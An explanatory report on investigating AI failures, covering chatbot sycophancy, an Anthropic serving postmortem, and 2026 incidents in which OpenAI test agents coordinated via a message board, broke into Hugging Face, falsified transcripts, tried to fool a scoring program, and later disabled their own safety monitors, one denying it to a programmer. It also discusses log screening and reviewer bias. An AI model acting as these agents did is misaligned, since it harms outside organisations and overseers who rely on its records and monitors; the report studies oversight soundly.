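Some of the answers counted in ChatGPT's 81.6% may have been good advice, since some people in a conflict need sympathy and polite criticism can still be honest. The forum's verdicts are also only its members' opinions. Telling both sides that they are not at fault is harder to defend, and ChatGPT did this 24.2 percentage points more often in the app than through the API. DeepSeek did it far less often in its app than through its API, so testing through an API does not always make a model look better than it is.

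Klem and Peters did not test GPT-4o, so their figures cannot show whether ChatGPT has become more or less sycophantic since April 2025. They also note that two common tests gave opposite rankings, with Gemini the most sycophantic model on one and the least on the other. A single score like the one in the GPT-5 card can therefore fall while another kind of flattery stays common. The evidence suggests that OpenAI reduced obvious flattery but that ChatGPT still often takes the user's side when it should not.

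### Anthropic's three faults

Some faults in a chatbot come from the equipment that runs it. In August and September 2025, three such faults gave users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude worse answers, as the company described in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's systems started sending about 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for very long inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. A second fault, from 25 August, occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A third began at about the same time and sometimes made the software drop the most probable next word.

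Engineers had seen a similar loss of words in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 they removed it because they believed they had fixed the root cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in the compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for the chips.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not easily distinguish these complaints from the usual ones and did not open an investigation until late in the month. Anthropic had tried changes on small groups first, and its evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. For example, if Claude writes a faulty line of code and corrects it later, a test that checks only the finished program will record a success, though the user had to wait for the correction.

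Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. They limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users have not reported, so engineers could not examine many of the exchanges they needed to reproduce the faults. Weakening the rules would leave people who tell a chatbot about their health or their marriage with less privacy. Some checks, however, don't require anyone to read conversations. For example, a program that compared the length of each request with the type of server that handled it could have found the first fault.

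Anthropic deployed a fix for the first fault on 4 September, 30 days after it began, and rolled back the changes behind the other two between 2 and 12 September. It announced on 12 September that it had identified the causes, according to its status log, *Model output quality* (2025). It promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users and to build tools for investigating complaints while preserving privacy.

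Engineers could not reproduce the third fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too. Engineers can roll back a change without fully diagnosing the fault if they know the earlier version works well enough. OpenAI had less reason to be confident of that when it went back to the earlier version, GG, and Knight Capital increased its losses by restoring software that contained Power Peg.

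## AI agents that reached real systems in 2026 and the investigations that followed

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. It takes a series of actions towards a goal, using the result of each to choose the next. An agent can work for days, and a company can run thousands of them at once, so people learn most of what agents did by reading the logs afterwards. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face shut them out after about two days, but OpenAI took nine days to recognise that the agents were its own.

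### Ten weeks of warnings

The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, and turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

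OpenAI's technical report of 26 August traces the behaviour to training in the spring. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking for it on an internal server, which OpenAI had provided only to supply software. Other agents found such notes and began to answer them, turning the server into a message board. By 26 May agents were reaching the internet, and at about that time an internal team noticed some of this activity.

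On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff linked it to ExploitGym and found the message board, but the employees on call advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents used the server so heavily that it failed, and staff then discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the server offline, blocked the route the agents had used and brought up a rebuilt server. The leaders in charge of incidents did not yet see why the message board mattered, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents had a new message board running within a day.

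Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. Some of this criticism depends on hindsight, since a note about a missing file would have looked trivial in May. The decision of 27 June is harder to defend because staff already knew which test was involved and that its agents were communicating. No customer depended on the test, so stopping it would have been far less disruptive than disconnecting Knight Capital's router. The repair in July was also narrow, like Knight's after its 2011 loss. OpenAI fixed a weakness in the server, but the agents still had the same reasons to look for another.

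Agents gained access to Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and extended it over the next two days. They ran code on 41 servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI system and said the company had detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI.

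OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an alert about a different attack, in which agents were targeting OpenAI's own infrastructure, led the company to connect the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. Staff investigating the alert found files that agents had stored in an outside account, including login credentials for Hugging Face. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already done so in response to the intrusion. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, the company might have taken much longer to connect them to the intrusion.

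The detection delay depends on which action counts as the first wrong one. It was nine days from the first access to Hugging Face on 11 July, but 69 days from the note of 12 May. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* counts roughly ten days from the agents' reported escape from the test environment, and adds that Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the FBI before it heard from OpenAI. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it found out, and told the public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

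### What the investigators read

At the end of July OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation. Two employees of METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on the same day as OpenAI's.

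Their two main records were a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. About 1,200 agents had left more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. Each transcript is the log of one agent's session, with its actions, their results, and the reasoning the model wrote out before it acted.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample helps show how an attack happened, but it tends to leave out agents that used the message board and did not join in. After the investigators questioned how OpenAI had assembled the data, the company invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. Wijk and colleagues say this significantly changed their report.

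They also tested whether the larger set was complete. They drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their transcripts included the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but that they could see only a little over 90% of the activity because individual transcripts had gaps. Other reviewers can use the same check whenever they have two records of the same events.

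About 700 of the 1,200 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, more than 90% joined. In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but also described it as useful to the other agents.

### How AI helped to read the logs

Many transcripts were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. If the average were two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one transcript and about 65 working years to read all 1,300.

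The investigators therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts, look for patterns and pick out passages for people to check. This used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. The analysis came to more than a thousand pages, so the investigators could not check all of it either.

The investigators took some time to notice mistakes made by their AI agents. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for transcripts in which the agents under investigation had falsified part of the record found 96 but missed others, including the transcript of the agent that had started the main message board. The count also depended on the definition. One search found that at least 20% of agents had shown interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches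 with looser criteria gave about 50%.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to accept the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a harmful change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless-sounding description. The model's first analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second analysis, the model wrote that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

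GPT-5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice of reviewer because some of the attacking agents ran on it. Wijk and colleagues found no case of it lying to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. A model from another company might have been less likely to share those agents' blind spots, but OpenAI would have had to give a competitor's model access to its research data.

Wijk and colleagues believe a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that nobody could have done the work by hand in the time available. Their findings are best supported where a person read the original passage or where the message board confirmed what a transcript showed. The percentages that come only from automated searches are rougher.

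### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The two reports of 26 August give different explanations for the agents' behavior. OpenAI's technical report largely agrees with Fortune (2026), which had reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the program that scored the test worked.

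The agents already had a way to produce the answers, which they had found within four hours, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary of the findings. But they had read a research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would check their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained in an unintended way. They hoped that records of other test runs, stored at Hugging Face, would help them deceive it. OpenAI had not actually included this check, so an agent could have submitted its answer and received full marks.

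The investigators' account is better supported because it explains why agents that could already produce the answers kept working for days. It also affects which fix would work. OpenAI could have made this behavior less likely by keeping answers off outside websites if the agents had been searching only for answers, but that would not have helped here.

Impossible tasks appear to have been a more important cause. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could work for longer were also more likely to join the board. OpenAI had set the impossible tasks by accident. Removing them from tests would not be enough to solve the problem, because people will also accidentally give agents impossible tasks in ordinary work.

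OpenAI then reviewed millions of sessions from training and earlier tests and found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, handed in a copy and received a reward, which made it more likely to do something similar later. In one training run for the research model, agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on. The rate of serious cases of unauthorised messages between agents rose sharply, but the overall rate stayed about the same, so someone tracking only the overall rate would have missed the problem.

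As with users' ratings of GPT-4o, OpenAI had trained a model on a measure of success that bad behaviour could also satisfy. The training records contained the evidence before the attack, but OpenAI did this review only afterwards, when it knew what to look for.

The investigators could not explain why many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They could not rule out that some agents had hidden their actions too well to be found. They also could not run the research model again to see whether it would repeat the behaviour, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. That was a sensible safety measure, but it prevented an experiment that could have shown how much the impossible tasks contributed to the behaviour.

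### Written reasoning as a record

The conclusions about motive rest largely on what the agents wrote before they acted, often called a chain of thought. Reviewers rarely have this advantage, since systems like Knight's router and Waymo's taxis didn't write out reasons for what they did. The agents' reasoning was often explicit. Some discussed how to make a false record convincing enough to fool the scoring program. Both reports found little or no sign that the agents were trying to fool human readers.

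The agents seemed to assume that the scoring program would not look at their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI tries not to train models on their reasoning. If a company punished models for what they wrote in their reasoning, the models could learn to leave out the incriminating parts without changing what they did. Reviewers would then lose their best evidence about motive.

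OpenAI has warned that its newest model's written reasoning has become a less dependable record. Agents' written reasoning was already hard to use in July, because they wrote in a compressed shorthand and the investigators were not sure what some phrases meant.

The records of agents' actions were not fully reliable either, and the reports are again hard to reconcile. OpenAI says that it saw attempts to manipulate these records, but that none affected the logs its scoring programs and monitors read. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. All of these entries were small, obvious tests. In one transcript, the recorded result did not match the command the agent appeared to have run. Both statements could be true if they refer to different logs or different attempts, but OpenAI does not explain the difference in its report.

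Reviewers therefore need records that agents cannot change, for the same reason that Two Sigma needed a reference copy of its models' parameters. Hugging Face's logs were one such record. The message board was less secure. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to the system that stored it, and OpenAI made the copy that the investigators used on 20 July. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but could not rule it out.

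### The terms of the outside investigation

METR took no payment from OpenAI apart from the computing credits, but OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. It chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts came from the last week of that period. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out this date restriction, which excluded the first message board in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response or its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it allowed them to quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning.

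Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions without an explicit note. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of their decisions while drafting and editing. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the version on the online forum LessWrong, argued that OpenAI should allow the kind of access and editorial independence that the NTSB has in accident investigations, and that if it does not, lawmakers should consider requiring it after serious incidents.

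The criticism is fair, but the investigation was valuable. The investigators contradicted OpenAI on the motive and documented falsified transcripts, and OpenAI published neither finding in its own report. OpenAI also gave them more data when they asked. But its cooperation was voluntary, and the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to invite an investigation. Knight Capital, by contrast, had to cooperate with its consultant under an SEC order.

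The excluded questions are also the most important for preventing another incident. In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says outside investigators should also ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. It accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing basic facts from a narrower investigation first. OpenAI has given its own answer to the question about training runs, using records that no outsider has checked.

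### Breaches that took longer to emerge

Other breaches took longer to become public. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic said that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests that went back to April. Anadolu Agency reported this in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, adding that harmful software published by one of the models had run on 15 systems. The earliest breach became public three to four months after it happened. In August, Meta disclosed a breach of one outside organisation. According to Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026), Meta said that a misconfiguration had given its model internet access during a security test.

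A misconfiguration explains how a model could reach an outside system, but not why it attacked one. In a test of hacking skills, a model might mistake a real company for part of the exercise. In the Hugging Face case, many of the agents had written in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, which rules out that explanation for them. Reviewers need the transcripts to tell these cases apart, because a mistake calls for a better-isolated test, while an attack the model had identified as outside its task also calls for changes to the model.

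Australia's government waited longer than Hugging Face for an explanation. On 18 June, an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The access was discovered in August, 44 to 74 days later. The government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days after the event and at least ten days after the discovery. An affected organisation won't know to change its passwords and check its own logs until somebody tells it what happened, so a delay in telling it can do harm even when the review has gone well.

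By 26 September, OpenAI's search of its own records had led it to notify more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that the company is searching about 50 petabytes of data and expects the work to take months. OpenAI says Hugging Face is still the most severe case it has found. The number of notifications does not show how many organisations suffered harm, and a search this large will probably find more cases.

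### Screening finished sessions

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked why AI companies had not been reading their agents' logs all along. He called reading them "101 of agent monitoring" in Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). OpenAI had screened some sessions, but it concentrated on agents that wrote code for its staff and gave less attention to research tests, where agents had fewer safeguards.

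In screening, a model first checks each session's reasoning and actions for signs of deception, cheating, data theft or attempts to get around safeguards. It passes suspicious sessions to staff, who read the relevant parts and decide whether to stop the work, correct the agent or dismiss the alert. Screening can cover every session, so it is much more likely than a human reviewer's random sample to include a rare and severe failure.

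False alarms make it difficult for staff to review every alert. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day and 100 of them contain serious misconduct. If the screening model catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, staff will receive about 5,090 alerts, of which fewer than 2% are real. At ten minutes each, reading them would take about 850 hours, a day's work for more than 100 people. The company can rank alerts by severity and send only the worst to staff immediately, but it then depends on the model to rate severity correctly, and a group of agents exchanging notes may not look serious until it is too late.

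Since the attack, OpenAI has been extending this monitoring, with the goal of covering every use of a model that has tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a suspicious finding, and the most serious alerts go to on-call staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. At this speed, alerts arrive while many agents are still working, so staff oversee long sessions on-the-loop and review short ones after the fact.

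Reviewing the agents' actions within an hour would have been enough to interrupt the events of July, because agents reached the internet three days before they reached Hugging Face. But some steps happened too quickly for an hourly review to stop them. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's credentials on the message board 26 minutes after the first successful data extraction.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This backtest is weak evidence because OpenAI designed the check after studying the same case. An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, they received an alert, identified the test and let it continue. The rule that staff must pause when in doubt addresses that failure more directly than additional alerts do.

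### What OpenAI changed, and the October incidents

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and had shut down work with the research model's family by 23 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. On 29 July it found another version from the family still in use, which shows how hard it can be to withdraw a model once researchers have made copies.

The longer-term changes include stricter isolation of tests, tools for stopping every run of a particular test at once, and clearer rules about who can order a pause. OpenAI is also changing what it rewards in training to discourage agents from cheating or going outside their task. Only this change addresses the behaviour itself. The other measures limit the damage if the training fails, or help staff notice problems sooner.

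OpenAI also reported that agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software it uses in its products. The result is preliminary and comes from a single test, ExploitGym.

The changes did not prevent further incidents. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI reported on 20 October that agents doing two internal coding jobs, on 3 and 6 October, had disabled or weakened systems that monitor them. It also said that one agent had then denied this to a programmer, and that it did not have a satisfying explanation. The incidents affected nobody outside the company, and OpenAI promised further reviews and stricter safety requirements, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026).

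Unlike the Hugging Face attack, these incidents occurred during ordinary work rather than a hacking test, involved different models, and did not include a break-in at another company. The isolation of tests may therefore have improved, though a few months without another breach on that scale is weak evidence, especially since OpenAI stopped running ExploitGym. But OpenAI had found that agents sometimes acted outside their task to get it done, and the October cases may be another form of that behavior. The company was still investigating whether the agents had followed instructions too zealously or tended specifically to avoid monitoring.

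OpenAI now monitors more of its agents' work, so it should find a larger share of their failures, and the number of reported incidents could rise even if the true failure rate falls. A better measure of whether agents are improving would be the number of serious failures per million sessions under the same monitoring, with people checking a random sample of the sessions that the monitoring had cleared. Agents that turn off their monitors would make this measure unreliable, because the sessions with the worst failures could be missing from the records. Before relying on it, OpenAI would have to compare the sessions it started against those it monitored and investigate every session that was not monitored.

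## Experiments on how well people judge past decisions

Logs and alerts help only if the people who read them can recognise a bad decision. Psychologists have studied this kind of judgement since the 1970s and found that people often judge a decision differently once they know how it turned out. Studies from 2026 that tested people checking the work of AI agents suggest that reviewers miss many errors, but these studies are few and the best documented are small.

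### How the ending changes the story

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. The classic experiments are in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. They then estimated the probability of four outcomes, which for the war were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a final sentence stating which outcome had happened, and for three of those groups it was false.

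English-speaking students who read no ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in every one, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they believed it had happened. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points.

The ending also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In a Hebrew-speaking group, students who thought the British had won rated its relevance 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. Someone looking for a root cause could also pick out the log entries that fit the known ending. Knight Capital's 97 e-mails are easy to recognise as a warning now, but the staff who received them did not know what would follow.

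Trying to ignore the outcome barely helped. When Fischhoff asked other students to answer as if they did not know what had happened, their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. Students who guessed what uninformed people would have said overestimated by 8.7 points. A reviewer faces much the same task when deciding what an engineer should have foreseen.

Later attempts to repeat these results have had mixed success. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. The successful study, from 2021, had 890 participants and found an average difference of 0.60 standard deviations, which means that about 73% of people who know the outcome would give a higher estimate than the average person who does not. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found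 no significant difference. Their pooled estimate was 0.12 standard deviations. Both failed replications also examined depressive symptoms, so they may not be independent. The bias is probably real, but its size seems to vary a lot between groups of people or versions of the test.

There is some evidence that hindsight and a case's outcome bias professionals. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* concludes that both affect how physicians judge acute care in retrospect. Its cases were short written descriptions, and it suggests that the bias could be stronger in a real investigation, where a longer file gives reviewers more signs of how the case ended.

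Hindsight can also inflate the count of errors. As *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* points out, the people who decide whether a diagnosis was a mistake usually know the correct answer by then, so they overestimate how likely that answer looked at the time. If hospital reviewers use these verdicts to measure an AI tool's error rate, the rate will include some misses that nobody could reasonably have avoided.

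### Good decisions with bad results

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its result even when one knows the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation for a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the decision at 0.85 on average when the man survived and at −0.05 when he died.

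Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, the average gap in ratings was 0.70. The gap might have been larger if the students had not seen both versions, since many said they remembered their first rating and repeated it. Baron and Hershey asked eight of them afterwards whether outcomes should affect such ratings. Seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias, as did all four who believed they had ignored the outcome.

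In another experiment, people judged choices between gambles after learning what the rejected gamble would have paid. They rated the same choice lower when the rejected gamble would have won. A reviewer could similarly mark down a trading program for declining a risky purchase just before the price rose, even though declining was the right decision.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Only 44 participants said the outcome should not count, and even they gave higher ratings after a success (1.71 compared with 0.96). Most of the others may have thought that a good decision is one that works. An organisation can settle what counts as a good decision by telling reviewers in writing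 to judge it on the information available at the time, but the ratings from those 44 participants show that this instruction would not be enough.

Neither study included people who judged the decision without knowing its result, so it is unclear how much failures make reviewers too harsh and how much successes make them too lenient. Leniency may be the greater danger for an automated system, because a faulty method can run for months before it causes visible harm.

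Reviewers should sometimes consider results. Baron and Hershey note that an outcome can be useful evidence about what the decision-maker knew, if the reviewer has no better source. Reviewers have less need for this evidence when a good log records what the decision-maker knew. Results are also informative over many similar decisions, though a single case doesn't justify the same conclusion. This is why bank supervisors count the days on which losses exceed a model's limit.

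These experiments concerned historical events and decisions made by people, so they do not show how strong either bias is when a machine makes the decision. Reviewers might blame software more or less readily than they would blame a doctor, but they would still know the outcome, and that knowledge produced the bias in the experiments.

### Debriefs and after-action reviews

Some organisations use a fixed set of questions to make reviews more reliable. In an after-action review, a type of debrief that the US Army developed for training, the people who carried out a task discuss what they intended, what happened, why the two differed, and what they will do next time. Meta-analyses by Tannenbaum and Cerasoli in 2013 and by Keiser and Arthur in 2021 found that debriefs improve performance on average. These meta-analyses mainly cover people reviewing their own work, so they are only indirect evidence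 about people reviewing a machine's work.

Part of the benefit of team debriefs probably does not carry over to reviews of AI systems. A nurse can act differently on the next shift after a debrief, whereas a fraud-detection program stays the same until an engineer changes it. Team members may also do better because they have talked to each other and agreed who does what. They can explain what they were trying to do, while reviewers of an AI system have to reconstruct the purpose of its actions from its specification and log.

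Comparing intention with result should still be useful if somebody wrote down the intention beforehand. Fischhoff describes a study in which people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. They later remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had occurred. This error is easier to avoid with machines because their predictions can be logged. If a hospital logs that its model gave a patient a 3% risk, a reviewer who remembers the figure as 30% can check it.

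A structured discussion does not remove hindsight bias by itself. *When common cognitive biases impact debriefing conversations* warns that people who lead debriefs after training simulations are particularly prone to it, because they have often run the same scenario many times. They may oversimplify the cause and leave other factors unexplored. An engineer who has seen three failures with the same cause could likewise settle on that cause for the fourth without looking for others.

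### People checking AI agents

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It reports three studies, each with 12 people using Magentic-UI, a system in which an AI agent operates a web browser and records its steps in text and screenshots.

In the first study, participants could step in while the agent worked and check its answer at the end. The researchers had chosen tasks that sometimes caused errors. Among attempts that did not run out of time or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together got the wrong result in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe searches, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. One participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in the shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held only two.

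The second study was closer to after-the-fact review, because participants judged whether the agent's answer was correct after it had finished. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps and the most with a summary based on the task's specification. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. Reviewers who judge a system's method therefore need to check the individual steps, because a summary of a sensible plan can leave out mistakes made in carrying it out.

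For the third study, the researchers built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers did not consider meaningful. When participants missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. A company that measured only review time would have judged the interface a success. However, the study had only 12 participants, so these figures are imprecise, and a moderate gain in accuracy remains possible.

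Reviewers may benefit more from a tool that searches the records for them than from a better display. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that carries out scientific research and a separate "audit agent" that answers questions about the system's records, traces claims to their evidence and reruns analyses. In an experiment, people looked for errors that the researchers had inserted in a paper and its code. People who could use the audit agent identified 14 times as many valid errors as those who reviewed the material by hand, and the proportion of their findings that matched inserted errors was nine times as high.

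Because a proportion cannot exceed 100%, the second ratio implies that the unaided group's was at most about 11%, a very poor result. The comparison was unequal. The unaided group had only the paper and code, while audit agents normally draw on the system's full logs and saved versions, so some of the gain may have come from better records. Queen and colleagues were also testing their own tool. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack found that AI log readers make mistakes too.

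Reviewers also fail to report some of the errors they notice. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) cites earlier research in which auditors left out valid findings because writing reports was tedious. It adds that a harmful statement is easy to overlook when it takes up one sentence of an otherwise reasonable reply. There is little direct evidence on how fatigue affects people who review finished logs, such as how much less they catch in the sixth hour than in the first. Most accounts of fatigue concern people who approve an agent's actions while it is running.

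### Correcting an error rate for what reviewers miss

A reviewer's mistakes distort an organisation's estimate of its error rate. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 decisions, 20 of which are wrong, and catches 14 of the errors (70%). The reviewer reports an error rate of 1.4%, when the true rate is 2%. In a system that makes 10,000 decisions a day, managers would expect 140 errors a day and get 200. If they know that the reviewer catches 70% of errors, they can divide 1.4% by 0.7 to recover the true rate.

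False alarms push the figure the other way. If the same reviewer objects to 1% of the 980 correct decisions, the report will contain about 10 more cases, and the rate will appear to be 2.4%. If s is the share of errors the reviewer catches and f is the share of correct decisions the reviewer wrongly rejects, then:

true error rate = (reported rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

Here the corrected rate is (2.38% − 1%) ÷ (70% − 1%), or 2%. The correction fixes the rate but doesn't change which cases the reviewer flagged. Engineers who receive these 24 cases will look for the causes of errors in 10 decisions that were sound, and they won't see six that were bad. If they also use the reviewer's verdicts for retraining, the six missed errors will be labelled as correct behaviour.

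### Ways to test and improve a review

Fischhoff's results suggest that asking reviewers to ignore an outcome is not enough, so someone has to remove it from the file. A bank could give a reviewer the log up to the moment its program blocked a card, ask for a written judgement, and only then reveal whether the payment was fraudulent. The files should include cases that ended well, or the reviewer will guess that each one ended badly. Hiding outcomes takes extra work, but it is probably worth it for decisions that could lead to blame or a costly change to the system. Reviewers still need the outcome later to establish ground truth and find the root cause.

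An organisation can also measure the bias in its own reviewers. Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, gave groups of doctors the same case with one of three endings: a suicide, a homicide or no incident. A company could similarly give groups of reviewers the same agent log with different endings, and any consistent difference between the groups' verdicts would come from the ending.

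Inserting cases with known errors shows how much reviewers miss. If a reviewer catches 35 of 50 inserted errors, the best estimate of s, the share of errors caught, is 70%, but the 95% range runs from about 56% to 81%. If we ignore false alarms, a reported error rate of 1.4% could then mean a true rate between 1.7% and 2.5%, even before allowing for chance in the sample of decisions. The inserted errors need to resemble real ones, because if they are easier to spot, the organisation will overestimate how many real errors its reviewers catch. Someone must remove the inserted cases from the records afterwards, so that nobody counts them as real failures or trains a model on them.

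A second reviewer helps if the two work independently. In *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026), two employees, without seeing each other's ratings, checked the same 507 findings that an AI agent had written about ten researchers. If each of two reviewers catches 70% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 91% (1 − 0.3 × 0.3).

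The overlap between two reviewers also gives an estimate of the errors both missed. Suppose each finds 14 errors and 10 are the same. The second reviewer has found 10 of the first reviewer's 14, about 71%, so the 14 errors the second reviewer found are probably about 71% of the total. That makes the total about 20, and since the reviewers found 18 between them, both missed about two. But if there are five more errors of a kind neither reviewer understands, the overlap and the estimate will stay the same. Two people with the same training are likely to share such gaps in understanding, so the second reviewer should have a different background where possible.

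### Losing the skill to review

People can also become worse reviewers over time. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as machines do more, but must still handle the cases the machines cannot. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that people who rely on them get less practice in looking for evidence, considering alternatives and noticing when something is abnormal. New employees may never learn the task well enough to judge it.

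Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and much of the research they cite concerns people who use AI or supervise it as it works. Someone who reviews finished decisions has more time and does not have to take over in an emergency, but still has to know what a good decision looks like. A fraud analyst who has spent five years reading a program's explanations, without investigating any payments, may not recognise a new kind of scam that the program also misses. Mitchell and colleagues cite similar shortcuts among experienced programmers, who assumed that an agent had done what its plan described or that code was correct because it passed its tests.

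This loss of skill is hard to notice because it makes the system look better. If the true error rate stays at 2% and the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 70% to 50%, the reported rate falls from 1.4% to 1%. Managers could take this as an improvement of almost 30% and reduce the number of reviewers. Regularly inserting known errors would show that the reported rate fell because reviewers were catching fewer errors, not because the system was making fewer.

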